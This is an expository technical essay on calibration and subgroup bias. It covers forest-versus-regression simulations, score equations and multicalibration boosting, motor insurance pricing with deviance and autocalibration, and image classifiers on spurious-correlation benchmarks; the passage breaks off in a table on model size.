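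## A simulation: random forest against linear regression

Ye and Li constructed a population in which a random forest often predicts more accurately than linear regression but can have larger subgroup bias. Both are standard methods. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and linear regression uses a weighted sum of the features as its prediction. Ye and Li published the formula that generates the outcomes, so anyone can work out where each model's errors come from.

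### The population and the results

Each person has five continuous features, $X_1$ to $X_5$, which follow independent standard normal distributions, and two yes/no features. $X_6$ is 1 for men and 0 for women, and $X_7$ is 1 for Black people and 0 for white people. The outcome is an amount:

$$Y = f_1(X_1,\dots,X_5) + f_2(X_6,X_7) + \text{noise},$$

$$f_1 = 1.2X_1 + 0.9X_2 + 0.6X_3 + 0.4X_4 + 0.2X_5 + 0.4X_1X_2 + 0.5(1 - X_2^2) + 0.8\sin X_1,$$

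$$f_2 = -0.7X_6 + 0.8X_7 + 0.4X_6X_7.$$

The first five terms of $f_1$ are linear. The sixth makes the effect of $X_1$ depend on $X_2$, the seventh is a curve, and the last is a wave. The group part, $f_2$, lowers the outcome by 0.7 for men, raises it by 0.8 for Black people, and adds another 0.4 for Black men. The noise has a standard deviation of $0.5\,(1 + 0.2X_1 + 0.3X_6 + 0.25X_7)$, so outcomes are harder to predict for men and for Black people.

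Ye and Li trained both models on samples of increasing size. On test data, they measured the overall squared error and the size of the bias in each group, averaged over 50 replications. They ran the models with all seven features and also with only the five continuous ones, which leaves out the group variables. The forest often has lower squared error than the linear model but can have larger subgroup bias. Leaving out the group variables increases the linear model's subgroup bias.

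The paper reports these results as plots. The simulated population was designed to separate accuracy from subgroup bias, so the simulation shows that the reversal can happen with ordinary methods, but it cannot show how often it happens in real data.

Much of the pattern follows from the formula itself. The table below assumes four groups of equal size, the same distribution of continuous features in each, and unlimited training data.

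| | Average outcome | Lowest possible squared error | Bias of linear model with group variables | Bias of best predictor without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 0 | 0.26 | −0.10 | +0.15 |
| White men | −0.7 | 0.43 | +0.10 | +0.85 |
| Black women | 0.8 | 0.40 | +0.10 | −0.65 |
| Black men | 0.5 | 0.61 | −0.10 | −0.35 |

Under these assumptions, the linear model with all seven features has an excess risk of about 0.71. About 0.70 of that comes from the wave, the curve and the interaction between $X_1$ and $X_2$, which a weighted sum cannot reproduce. The remaining 0.01 comes from subgroup bias. A forest can learn much of what the linear model misses, so it can be quite biased and still have the lower squared error. A bias of 0.2 in every group, twice that of the linear model, would add 0.04 to its squared error.

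The last column applies to any model, including both the forest and the linear model, because a person's group can't be inferred from the continuous features. The best available prediction therefore uses the overall average of $f_2$, 0.15, for everybody. That is 0.85 too high for white men and 0.65 too low for Black women, and it adds 0.32 to the excess risk.

### Why least squares balances each group

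The linear model's small bias follows from how least squares works. Let $x_{ij}$ be the value of feature $j$ for person $i$, and let $\hat f_i = \sum_j \beta_j x_{ij}$ be the prediction. Least squares chooses the coefficients $\beta_j$ that minimise

$$\sum_i (y_i - \hat f_i)^2 .$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to every coefficient is zero. Differentiating with respect to $\beta_j$ and dividing by −2 gives one equation for each feature:

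$$\sum_i x_{ij}\,(y_i - \hat f_i) = 0 .$$

Statisticians call these the score equations, and the differences $y_i - \hat f_i$ the residuals. A model with an intercept has a feature that equals 1 for everyone, so its residuals add up to zero over the whole training set. If another feature equals 1 for men and 0 for women, its equation includes only the men's residuals, so these must add up to zero too. Subtracting the men's equation from the intercept's gives the same result for women. Each group's average prediction therefore equals its average outcome in the training data.

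The argument extends to many regressions for yes/no outcomes and counts. These models pass the weighted sum $\eta_i = \sum_j \beta_j x_{ij}$ through a function to get the prediction $\mu_i$, and they choose the coefficients that make the observed data most probable. For the usual families of distributions, this means maximising

$$\sum_i \bigl(y_i\eta_i - \kappa(\eta_i)\bigr), \qquad \mu_i = \kappa'(\eta_i),$$

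where the function $\kappa$ depends on the distribution. In logistic regression it is $\log(1+e^{\eta})$, and in Poisson regression with a logarithmic link it is $e^{\eta}$. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$\sum_i x_{ij}\,(y_i - \mu_i) = 0,$$

which has the same form as the equations for least squares.

Statisticians call this pairing of distribution and function the canonical link. With any other link, the chain rule adds a factor $\omega_i$ that varies from person to person. The equations become $\sum_i x_{ij}\,\omega_i\,(y_i - \mu_i) = 0$, so only the weighted residuals have to add up to zero. *The Balance Property* (2026) proves that total predictions match total outcomes under the canonical link, and notes that they generally don't under other links. The property takes its name from insurance, where premiums have to cover claims. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*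 (2022) shows that it also holds within every category of a feature if each category has its own indicator.

The balance is exact only on the training data. In one example from *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*, the average gap between a corrected least-squares model's predictions and the outcomes was exactly 0 on the training data and 109 on the test data, in the units of the outcome. A t-test gave a p-value of 0.76, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size. In Ye and Li's population, the linear model's residuals have a standard deviation of about 1.07. The average prediction for a group would therefore typically miss the true average by about 0.11 with 100 training members in the group, and by about 0.011 with 10,000.

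The score equations also prevent bias only for groups that have their own indicators. The linear model has one for men and one for Black people, so with enough data it has no bias for men, women, Black people or white people. It has no term for Black men, so it cannot fit the extra 0.4 that $f_2$ adds for them. This produces the biases of 0.10 in the table, which cancel within each of the four larger groups. Adding the product $X_6X_7$ as a feature would remove these biases.

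### Why a forest does not

A regression tree splits people repeatedly by their features and predicts the average outcome in each final set, called a leaf. The residuals in each leaf therefore sum to zero on the sample used to grow the tree. But most leaves do not correspond to demographic groups. If a tree separates people by $X_1$ and $X_2$ and stops before it splits on gender, men and women in the same leaf get the same prediction, which is too high for one group and too low for the other.

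Trees tend to split first on the features that reduce squared error most. Under the equal-groups assumption, $X_1$ alone accounts for about 2.9 units of variance in the outcome, compared with 0.32 for the two group variables together. Random forests also commonly consider only a random subset of features at each split, so gender may be excluded even where splitting on it would reduce error.

Averaging then mixes trees that separate the groups with trees that don't, which shrinks the predicted differences between groups. If a quarter of the trees pooled all four groups and the rest separated them perfectly, the forest's predictions would be too high for white men by a quarter of 0.85, or 0.21, and too low for Black women by a quarter of 0.65, or 0.16. Both biases exceed the linear model's 0.10, but together with the smaller biases for the other two groups, they add only 0.02 to the squared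 error. No later step in growing the forest checks whether the residuals balance in each group.

Random forests can make systematic errors even when the data isn't divided into groups. *A Numerical Transform of Random Forest Regressors corrects Systematically-Biased Predictions* (2020) tested them on synthetic data in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the features. The forests' predictions were persistently biased, while linear regression fitted the test data exactly. Boosting, which fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier trees, eliminated the bias. Fitting to the remaining errors can also correct errors within groups.

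### Auditing and correcting a finished model

Ye and Li's multicalibration boosting generalises an algorithm that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced. In its simplest form, the original algorithm starts by predicting 0.5 for everyone, then goes through a list of groups. Whenever a group's average prediction differs from its average outcome by more than a tolerance $\alpha$, the algorithm shifts every member's prediction by the difference. It stops once no group needs a shift. Developers can start from a finished model's predictions instead of 0.5.

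Each shift lowers squared error. When excess risk is split by group, shifting all of a group's predictions by its bias removes the squared-bias term and leaves the variance term unchanged. So if a cell (any set of people) makes up a share $w$ of the population and has bias $b$, removing that bias lowers overall squared error by $wb^2$.

The feature-only predictor from the two-group example has a Brier score of 0.1988 before rounding. Correcting both groups lowers the score to 0.1924:

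| Cell corrected | Share $w$ | Bias $b$ | Reduction $wb^2$ | Brier score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of B | 0.2 | −0.16 | 0.00512 | 0.1937 |
| All of A | 0.8 | +0.04 | 0.00128 | 0.1924 |

Neither group has any bias left, so the simple algorithm stops. But members of B now get either 0.34 or 0.66 when all of them have a true chance of 0.5. To find such errors, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues divide each group further by the current prediction and audit the resulting cells. If we start again from the feature-only predictor, two corrections are enough to reach the best possible score:

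| Cell corrected | Share $w$ | Bias $b$ | Reduction $wb^2$ | Brier score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, prediction 0.18 | 0.1 | −0.32 | 0.01024 | 0.1886 |
| A, prediction 0.18 | 0.4 | +0.08 | 0.00256 | 0.1860 |

With full knowledge of the population, removing subgroup bias never reduces accuracy. A random forest with subgroup bias may still be more accurate than a linear model, but it would be even more accurate without that bias.

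The formula $wb^2$ also implies that the algorithm stops. If every group has a share of at least $\gamma$, each shift in the simple version removes at least $\alpha^2\gamma$ from the squared error. For probabilities, squared error is between 0 and 1, so there can be at most $1/(\alpha^2\gamma)$ shifts. With a tolerance of $\alpha = 0.05$ and a minimum share of $\gamma = 0.1$, the limit is 4,000 shifts. Dividing the groups into prediction ranges raises the limit because the cells are smaller.

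Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove a guarantee for any starting model, but it allows squared error to rise by up to $6\alpha$. Even at $\alpha = 0.01$, that limit is 0.06, nearly five times the total improvement in the example. The formula for individual shifts gives a better idea of what a correction is likely to do.

Finding a cell to correct can take far longer than correcting it. The basic algorithm checks every group on the list, which is impractical when the list is very long. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that speeding up the search is essentially as hard as a standard problem in learning theory: finding a rule that is at least slightly correlated with given labels whenever some rule on the list is clearly correlated with them. Efficient methods exist for some kinds of lists, but researchers consider the problem hard in general.

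Ye and Li's version allows corrections that vary within a cell. It uses two sets of data, one to fit corrections and the other to judge them:

1. Start with the predictions of any finished model.
2. Divide people into cells by group and by current prediction. In the simulation, Ye and Li used either no division by group or the four demographic groups, and one, two or four prediction ranges.
3. In each cell, use the first dataset to fit a correction to the model's errors. The correction can be a constant, a weighted sum of features or a decision tree.
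4. Use the second dataset to measure how strongly each correction is associated with the remaining errors, and select the one with the strongest association.
5. If the association, adjusted for the size of the correction, is below the tolerance $\alpha$, stop. Otherwise, apply some fraction of the correction and return to step 2.

With enough data, the procedure provably stops after a number of steps of order $1/\alpha^2$, or of order $\log(1/\alpha^2)$ for squared error. When it stops, the bias of any group that the corrections can target is at most $2\alpha/(\kappa\sqrt{\pi_g})$, where $\pi_g$ is the group's share of the population and $\kappa$ is 1 if the search always finds the worst error and smaller if it finds only a fraction of it. As with the limit based on excess risk, the guarantee is weaker for small groups.

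### How correction can increase error in finite samples

In practice, developers have to estimate each bias from a limited sample. Suppose they have $n$ records, of which about $nw$ fall in a given cell, and the outcomes in that cell vary around the predictions with variance $s^2$. The estimated bias then misses the true one by a random error with variance $s^2/(nw)$. Subtracting the estimate removes $b^2$ from the cell's squared error but adds $s^2/(nw)$ on average. Multiplying by the cell's share gives the expected change over the population:

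$$-wb^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}.$$

Correcting a cell adds $s^2/n$ of noise to the overall squared error regardless of the cell's size, but the gain is smaller for smaller cells. Correcting a cell of ten people adds as much noise as correcting a cell of a thousand, if their outcomes are equally variable.

In the two-group example, a correction can reduce squared error by at most 0.0128. With 1,000 records, the two corrections that achieve this add a negligible 0.00025 and 0.00009 to the error. But if a developer splits the same 1,000 people into 100 cells and corrects every cell, the corrections add about 0.0186, even if the average $s^2$ is as low as the best possible score of 0.186, so squared error rises on balance.

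Ye and Li's linear model has even less to gain from constant shifts. Under the equal-groups assumption, removing its bias in the four demographic groups would reduce error by 0.01, but estimating the four shifts from 1,000 records would add about 0.005. Splitting each group into four prediction ranges would require sixteen shifts, which would add about 0.018 instead.

Searching for the most biased cell makes the problem worse. When there are many cells, chance has often exaggerated the error in the one that looks most biased, and each audit depends on the corrections already made. The safest remedy is to use new data in every round, but this requires a lot of data. In Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' simplest analysis, the number of records needed grows in proportion to $1/\gamma^6$, so halving the size of the smallest group requires 64 times as many. They reduce this to $1/\gamma^{3/2}$, or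 a factor of about 2.8, by limiting the information the algorithm gets from the data. The algorithm submits its current average for a cell and receives a noisy correction only if that average is clearly wrong.

Another remedy is to stop early. Ye and Li started with the linear model and repeatedly corrected it with decision trees. Excess risk fell at first, then rose as the corrections began to fit noise. The best stopping point depended on the total size of the steps taken and was nearly the same whatever the size of each step. With more data, it came later and its exact position mattered less. Choosing it by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on data left out of the fitting, worked well in all their settings. Rules that stop after a period without improvement did slightly worse because they set aside additional data for monitoring.

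Running too many rounds can harm calibration itself. In *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting*, Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to random forests on five real datasets. Multicalibration error fell steadily on the training data, but on new data it often fell and then rose again, by up to about a third on the smaller datasets. When the predictions were not rescaled between rounds, error on new data was lowest within two rounds for the three datasets of at most 2,000 records, and around the sixth round for the two with more than 20,000. Five datasets are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern matches an added error of $s^2/n$ per correction.

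### The trade-off between calibration and risk

Ye and Li found that using more groups and narrower prediction ranges improved calibration but could slightly increase excess risk, especially when many cells were small. They also compared the lowest squared error that each approach reached. Multicalibration boosting, which corrects the model for groups, had a lower error than the uncorrected model but a higher error than ordinary boosting, which ignores groups.

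The type of correction mattered more than the number of prediction ranges. When the procedure did not divide people by group, constant shifts to either the linear model or the forest improved calibration only a little and soon increased excess risk. Decision trees, which can use all the features to locate errors, reduced bias and squared error much more. They also performed best on groups that no single feature defines, such as people with an unusually large product of $X_1$ and $X_2$.

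Dividing people into the four demographic groups made constant shifts effective for the forest. For the linear model, these shifts reduced squared error only if the model or the correction step had not already used the group variables. This agrees with the score equations, since a linear model with group indicators has already made nearly all the constant adjustments that would help. When neither the model nor the correction step had group information, every type of correction, including the decision trees, left the average subgroup bias almost unchanged.

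## Motor insurance: boosted trees against regression pricing

Motor insurers can choose between regression and more flexible models to set prices. A premium starts from the expected cost of a driver's claims, usually the number of claims the driver is expected to make in a year times the average cost of a claim. Actuaries call this the pure premium, and add expenses and profit later. If the pure premiums add up to less than the claims, the insurer loses money, however well it ranks its drivers by risk.

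The premiums should also match the claims within each class of driver. Suppose an insurer charges young drivers too little and older drivers too much, by the same total amount. Its total premiums match its total claims at first, but competitors can offer the older drivers a better price. As the older drivers leave, the insurer keeps the drivers whose premiums don't cover their claims, a process called adverse selection.

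### From marginal totals to machine learning

Actuaries turned this requirement into a pricing method in the 1960s. According to *The Balance Property*, Bailey and Jung independently introduced the method of marginal totals, under which premiums must reproduce the observed claims for every level of every rating factor. In this invented example, each class has 1,000 drivers, and the premium is the product of one number for age and one for area:

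| | Observed claims | Claims the premiums cover |
|---|---|---|
| Young, city | 100 | 90 |
| Young, country | 20 | 30 |
| Older, city | 50 | 60 |
| Older, country | 30 | 20 |

Young drivers made 120 claims, and their premiums cover 120. The totals also match for older drivers (80), the city (150) and the country (50). But like the linear model in the simulation, the method doesn't balance combinations of factors, so the premiums are wrong by 10 claims in each of the four classes.

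Statisticians later showed that a Poisson regression with a logarithmic link gives the same premiums. Like least squares and logistic regression, it is a generalised linear model (GLM) whose score equations balance the training data in total and for every category that has its own indicator. In insurance, the balance property weights each policy by its time on cover. If $w_i$ is that time for policy $i$, $Y_i$ its claims per year and $\hat\mu_i$ the prediction, then

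$$\sum_i w_i\,\hat\mu_i = \sum_i w_i\,Y_i .$$

Some common pricing regressions lack this property. Actuaries often model the size of claims with a gamma distribution and a logarithmic link, which is not the gamma's canonical link, so predicted and actual totals generally differ. Insurers usually correct this by shifting the intercept until the totals match.

Boosted trees and neural networks have no score equations that make their predictions add up to the observed totals. Charpentier, Denuit and Trufin (2021) argue in *Autocalibration and Tweedie-Dominance for Insurance Pricing with Machine Learning* that actuaries adopted these models as natural successors to GLMs and gradually forgot about this balance between predicted and observed totals. Actuaries kept deviance, the GLM's measure of fit, without the guarantee of balance that had come with it.

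### Deviance and a portfolio priced 19% too low

Deviance measures how much less probable the data are under a model's predictions than under predictions that match every outcome exactly. For a claim count $y$ and a prediction $m$, the Poisson version is

$$L(y,m) = 2\left(y\ln\frac{y}{m} - (y - m)\right),$$

where the first term is zero if $y = 0$. Lower is better. A prediction of 0.1 claims costs 0.2 for a driver who makes no claim and 2.81 for a driver who makes one. Like squared error, deviance is lowest on average when the prediction is the true expected amount. If the true rate is $\mu$ and $m$ is close to it, the average excess is about $(m-\mu)^2/\mu$, so an error of a given size costs more when the true rate is low.

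Charpentier and colleagues compared three models on a widely used French dataset of 678,013 motor liability policies. The dataset records the number of claims, the time on cover, and details such as the driver's age, the car's age and power, the region and the driver's claims record. They trained a GLM, a generalised additive model (GAM), which allows curved effects, and a boosted model with 30 trees on a random 70% of the policies. The observed rate was 0.1012 claims per year.

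| | GLM | GAM | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 0.1087 | 0.1092 | 0.0820 |
| Difference from observed rate | +7% | +8% | −19% |
| Average after correction | 0.1063 | 0.1072 | 0.1037 |

The GLM has a 7% excess despite its balance property, which weights policies by their time on cover. The averages in the table count every policy equally, so the excess suggests that policies with short cover have higher predicted rates. If so, the shortfall of the boosted trees, whose average is 25% below the GLM's, is really more than 19%.

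Charpentier and colleagues also proved a result about how deviance can tolerate such a shortfall. For two premium rules $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ with average deviances $D_1$ and $D_2$,

$$\tfrac12(D_1 - D_2) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\pi_1] - \mathbb{E}[\pi_2]}_{\text{average premium}} + \underbrace{\int_0^\infty \Bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y\,\mathbf 1\{\pi_1\le t\}\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[Y\,\mathbf 1\{\pi_2\le t\}\bigr]\Bigr)\frac{dt}{t}}_{\text{claims among drivers with low premiums}} .$$

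The second rule has the lower deviance when the right-hand side is positive. The first part of that side is positive if the second rule charges less on average. The other part compares the claims of drivers who pay at most $t$ under each rule, for every $t$. It is positive if the drivers to whom the second rule gives low premiums make fewer claims than those to whom the first rule does, which happens when the second rule separates good risks from bad ones better. A flexible model can separate risks so much better that its deviance falls even though its premiums add up to the wrong total.

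They conclude that a larger shortfall is "advantageous", which is true of the first part alone. Cutting every premium also moves more drivers below each level $t$, and this raises the other part. If the total was right to begin with and the insurer multiplies every premium by $k$, deviance changes by

$$2\,\bar y\,(k - 1 - \ln k),$$

where $\bar y$ is the average claim rate. This is positive for every $k$ except 1, so underpricing the whole portfolio always costs something.

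However, cutting every premium by 19% raises the deviance by only about 0.0042 per year of cover at the French claim rate. *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) reports test deviances on the French data of 0.4865 for a flat rate, 0.4662 for a Poisson GLM and 0.4615 for a neural network. The network's deviance was 0.0047 lower than the GLM's, so if its total was right, it would still have had the lower deviance after a 19% cut to every premium.

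### Early stopping

Deviance is lowest at the true rates, so something else must cause a model to miss them. Wüthrich (2021), in *The balance property in neural network modelling*, attributes the error to early stopping. The last layer of a neural network is a regression on features computed by the earlier layers. At the minimum of the loss, that regression's predicted total would match the observed total, as a GLM's does. But a flexible network trained to the minimum would fit the noise in its training data, so developers stop earlier, and the totals then generally differ.

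Wüthrich proposes keeping the features from the stopped network and refitting the last layer as an ordinary regression. This restores the balance property, though it can overfit if the layer has many features. Shifting only the intercept is simpler but improves the fit less.

This explanation doesn't determine whether the premiums will be too high or too low, but with boosted trees there is a reason to expect them to be too low. Boosting usually starts by predicting the observed average for everyone, so the predicted total is right before the first tree. Each tree then moves the predictions part of the way towards the outcomes, usually on a logarithmic scale for claim counts. Suppose half of the drivers have a true rate of 0.05 and half have 0.15. If boosting stops when the predictions have moved halfway from 0.10 to the true rates on a logarithmic scale, they are 0.071 and 0.122. Their average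 is 0.097, which is 3.4% too low. The shortfall in this example is never above 3.5%, wherever boosting stops.

The French GLM's predictions had a similar spread, with 80% between 0.061 and 0.168, so this effect probably explains only a few percentage points of the 19% shortfall. The settings or the software may explain much of the rest, since other boosted models on the same data came much closer to the total.

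### Autocalibration

Correcting the total is easy, but premiums can still be too high for drivers at one price and too low for drivers at another. Actuaries therefore ask for autocalibration, their name for calibration over everyone, applied to premiums. It means that the premiums from each set of drivers who pay the same price match that set's claims on average, so the total is also right.

When calibration is measured only across all policyholders, errors for different classes can cancel. Gatti (2026), in *Assessing model calibration with boosting trees*, gives the example of two equally large classes that both pay 8, although their expected claims are 6 and 10.

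Charpentier and colleagues correct a finished model by replacing each premium with the claim rate of policies with similar premiums. In their main analysis, they use the nearest 5% of policies. For the boosted trees, this raised the average prediction from 0.0820 to 0.1037. The correction barely changed the order of the premiums, with a rank correlation of 0.99 between old and new.

Chevalier and Côté (2025), in *From Point to probabilistic gradient boosting for claim frequency and severity prediction*, provide evidence that boosting can improve accuracy without worsening balance. They trained nine boosting algorithms and two regression models on five insurance datasets, including the French one, and rescaled the predictions to match the training totals. On the French test data, the GLM's predicted total was 0.33% too low, while the totals from XGBoost and CatBoost, two popular boosting programs,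 were 0.17% and 0.09% too high. Both programs were also more accurate, reducing deviance by about 25% relative to a constant prediction, compared with 20% for the GLM.

One program, LightGBM, predicted a total that was 54% too low, although its deviance was as good as that of the best models. The two results can hardly come from the same predictions, because by the formula for a uniform cut, a shortfall that large would raise deviance by more than a GLM normally lowers it relative to a flat rate. The cause seems more likely to be an error in how the software handled time on cover than a weakness of boosting.

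Regression did no better on autocalibration. On the French data, a statistical test rejected autocalibration for every model, including the GLM. On the Belgian data, it did not reject autocalibration for the GLM, XGBoost or CatBoost. The French dataset is about four times as large, so the test can detect smaller departures there. These results concern the total and the premium levels. For classes of driver with their own indicators, such as regions, regression still has a guarantee that boosting lacks.

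The claim that flexible models underprice has become weaker. In the preprint, Charpentier and colleagues reported that boosted trees and neural networks generally underestimate total claims by a significant amount. In the journal version, Denuit, Charpentier and Trufin (2021) say only that the totals these models predict often differ from the actual total.

### Correcting premiums by vehicle age

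In *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing*, Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin (2026) examined what autocalibration leaves uncorrected. They split a version of the French data with 677,991 policies into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. Their baseline was a Poisson GAM. They divided cars into three age groups (up to three years, over three and up to nine, and over nine) and drivers into ten premium bands.

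The baseline's premiums were right on average but too low in the highest bands. Autocalibration removed this pattern. Within a single premium band, however, some owners still paid too much for the age of their car and others too little. It is unclear whether the baseline used vehicle age, because the paper lists it among the rating variables but later says that it served only for calibration. If the baseline omitted it, that would explain these biases.

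Multicalibration, here meaning autocalibration within each vehicle-age group, nearly eliminated the biases. The procedure, which resembles those of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues and of Ye and Li, divides policies into cells by premium band and vehicle age. Small cells are noisy, so it pulls each cell's average gap between claims and premiums towards the average gap for the whole band. The cell's own gap gets the weight $w/(w+c)$, where $w$ is the cell's total time on cover and $c$ is a constant. Each round adds a fifth of this weighted average to every premium in the cell.

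Setting $c$ very high makes the procedure ignore vehicle age, which gives autocalibration alone. Denuit and colleagues also tried a one-step method, isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve of claims against premiums. To multicalibrate, they fitted a separate curve for each group.

| | Test deviance | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 36,311 | 0.578 |
| Autocalibrated, repeated steps | 33,883 | 0.724 |
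| Autocalibrated, one step | 33,912 | 0.722 |
| Multicalibrated, repeated steps | 33,780 | 0.688 |
| Multicalibrated, one step | 33,809 | 0.694 |

Denuit and colleagues prove that, with full knowledge of the population, autocalibrating a premium never raises deviance, and multicalibrating it lowers deviance at least as much. The deviances in the table follow this order. Removing subgroup bias was already known not to reduce accuracy measured by squared error, and the proof extends this to deviance.

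The second correction lowered deviance by only 103, or 0.3%, but that corresponds to a typical price error of about 12% for a vehicle-age group within a band. When predictions are nearly right, the excess deviance is roughly the number of claims times the squared relative error. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026) reports about 1.9 policies per year of cover in its French test data, so at 0.10 claims per year, the 135,598 test policies would have had about 7,300 claims. Dividing 103 by 7,300 and taking the square root gives about 12%. An insurer that looked only at deviance could easily dismiss the improvement, although many customers would notice a 12% change in their premium.

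With limited data, correction can also make predictions worse. When Denuit and colleagues treated vehicle age as a continuous number, iterative multicalibration lowered deviance only from 33,793 to 33,782, and the one-step version raised it from 33,799 to 33,815.

### Two accuracy measures that disagree

The multicalibrated premium has the best deviance in the table, but the autocalibrated premium has a better Gini coefficient, 0.724 against 0.688. To compute a Gini coefficient, actuaries sort drivers from the lowest premium to the highest and plot the cumulative share of claims against the cumulative share of drivers. The coefficient is twice the area between this curve and the diagonal. It is high when drivers with low premiums make few claims. Like AUC, it depends only on the order of the predictions.

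Two such measures can easily rank models differently. *Model Selection with Gini Indices under Auto-Calibration* (2022) shows that picking the model with the highest Gini coefficient can be the wrong choice. The method is sound if every candidate is autocalibrated, because the order and size of the predictions are then linked.

The disagreement is surprising because both corrected premiums are meant to be autocalibrated. Using vehicle age as well spreads the premiums further apart, and if the premiums are exactly autocalibrated, more spread of this kind cannot lower the Gini coefficient. The fall from 0.724 to 0.688 is therefore not good evidence that calibrating for vehicle age makes a premium worse at ranking drivers. With continuous vehicle age and the one-step method, the coefficient rose from 0.697 to 0.702 while deviance got worse.

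The jump from the baseline's 0.578 to 0.722 is even harder to explain. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two premiums, but it can make them equal, which can raise the coefficient where the baseline had ranked drivers wrongly. However, the baseline's main fault was charging too little in the highest bands, an error in the size of the premiums more than in their order. The rise seems too large to come from correcting that, and may reflect the way the coefficient was calculated. I would therefore use deviance to compare these premiums.

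The deviance figures suggest that the baseline was weak. Its total deviance of 36,311 over 135,598 policies is 0.268 per policy. On similar French data, *The Credibility Transformer* (2024) reports 0.254 for a flat rate, 0.241 for a GLM and 0.237 for its best neural network. The baseline therefore appears worse than charging everyone the same, and the multicalibrated premium, at 0.249, is still less accurate than an ordinary GLM. The comparison is rough because the versions of the data and the test samples may differ. But the first correction lowered deviance by 6.7%, more than the 5.3% gap between the flat rate and the GLM. Adjusting a competent model's premiums by price level should not reduce deviance that much.

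The study therefore shows that autocalibration can leave biases by vehicle age and that a further correction can remove them. But it is poor evidence of how much accuracy an insurer with a good model would gain.

### When the law forbids using a trait

An insurer may charge different prices for old and new cars, so it can correct a bias by vehicle age. In the European Union, it cannot correct a bias by sex this way. The European Court of Justice ruled in the *Test-Achats* case in 2011 that insurers may not discriminate by sex, and since 21 December 2012 they have had to offer the same premiums and benefits to men and women who are alike in every rating factor.

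This generally rules out calibration for each sex. Suppose men make 0.12 claims a year and women 0.08, there are equally many of each, and the insurer has no other information. The unisex premium is 0.10, which is autocalibrated but 0.02 too low for men and 0.02 too high for women. Correcting it would mean charging men 0.12 and women 0.08, which the law forbids. Denuit and colleagues prove more generally that the corrected premium $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \pi(X), S]$, where $\pi(X)$ is the original premium and $S$ is a trait, is independent of the trait only if people who pay the same original premium already have the same average claims whatever their trait.

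The ban reduces overall accuracy only slightly in this example. It raises average deviance by 0.004 per year of cover, which is less than 1% of the flat rate's deviance of 0.4865 on the French data. But women pay 25% more than their expected claims, and men pay 17% less than theirs.

Other rating factors can sometimes resolve the conflict. Suppose the difference between the sexes arises entirely because men drive more. Long-distance drivers of either sex average 0.14 claims a year, and short-distance drivers average 0.06. If 75% of men and 25% of women drive long distances, the averages are the same as before, 0.12 for men and 0.08 for women. An insurer that charges by distance then has a premium that is calibrated for both sexes without using sex. Men still pay more on average, which Denuit and colleagues call indirect discrimination.

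European Commission guidelines allow this as long as the factor itself affects claims. Insurers may not use a factor that is correlated with sex but does not itself affect claims. They can therefore reduce the bias by measuring the causes of risk better, but not by finding a substitute for sex. Developers of medical risk scores face a related choice about whether to leave out race.

The unisex rule applies to the price customers pay. Denuit and colleagues distinguish this commercial premium from the technical premium, which is an insurer's internal estimate of what a policy will cost. The technical premium generally does reflect sex. The difference between the two premiums is the amount by which the rule makes one customer subsidise another. An insurer can therefore have a cost estimate that is calibrated for each sex but be barred from charging that amount.

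## Image classifiers: larger networks and rare groups

An image classifier learns its own features from pixels, whereas insurers choose the rating factors their models use. A feature that helps the classifier label most images correctly can cause errors on a few. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training images but has no causal basis, so it may fail elsewhere. Studies of spurious correlations mostly measure accuracy as the share of images labelled correctly, so their results concern classification error, which can change without a matching change in calibration.

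### The Waterbirds data

The standard test case is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of forests, lakes or oceans. In the training set, about 95% of waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, appear on water, and about 95% of landbirds appear on land. *SAGE* (2026) lists the exact counts:

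| | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |

A rule that uses only the background, labeling images "waterbird" if it is water and "landbird" if it is land, correctly labels 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%. It mislabels every waterbird on land, but that group is so small that these errors lower overall accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points.

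In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on each background, so researchers have enough images to measure accuracy in the rare groups. To calculate average accuracy, they weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training images.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It labelled 97.3% of test images correctly on average but only 60.0% in its worst group. It labelled every training image correctly, so nobody could have found the problem by checking its training accuracy.

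### Average and worst-group error as models grow

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied model size on two datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognise blond hair. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men, so gender is the misleading feature.

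The CelebA models were 10-layer networks whose width, the number of features per layer, ranged from 1 to 96. The Waterbirds models were logistic regressions on between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of features from a fixed, pretrained network. In both series, only the larger models could label every training image correctly.

Their main experiments reweighted the training loss so that every group counted equally. If $\hat p_g$ is group $g$'s share of the training images, the model minimises

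$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{1}{\hat p_{g_i}}\,\ell(R_i, y_i),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss for one image. Each waterbird on land then counts about 62 times as much as each landbird on land.

| Model and training | CelebA, average error | CelebA, worst-group error | Waterbirds, worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, reweighted | 11.3% | 25.6% | 26.6% |
| Large, reweighted | below 11.3% | over 60% | 42.4% at best |
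| Large, ordinary | 4.6% | over 50% | about 44% |

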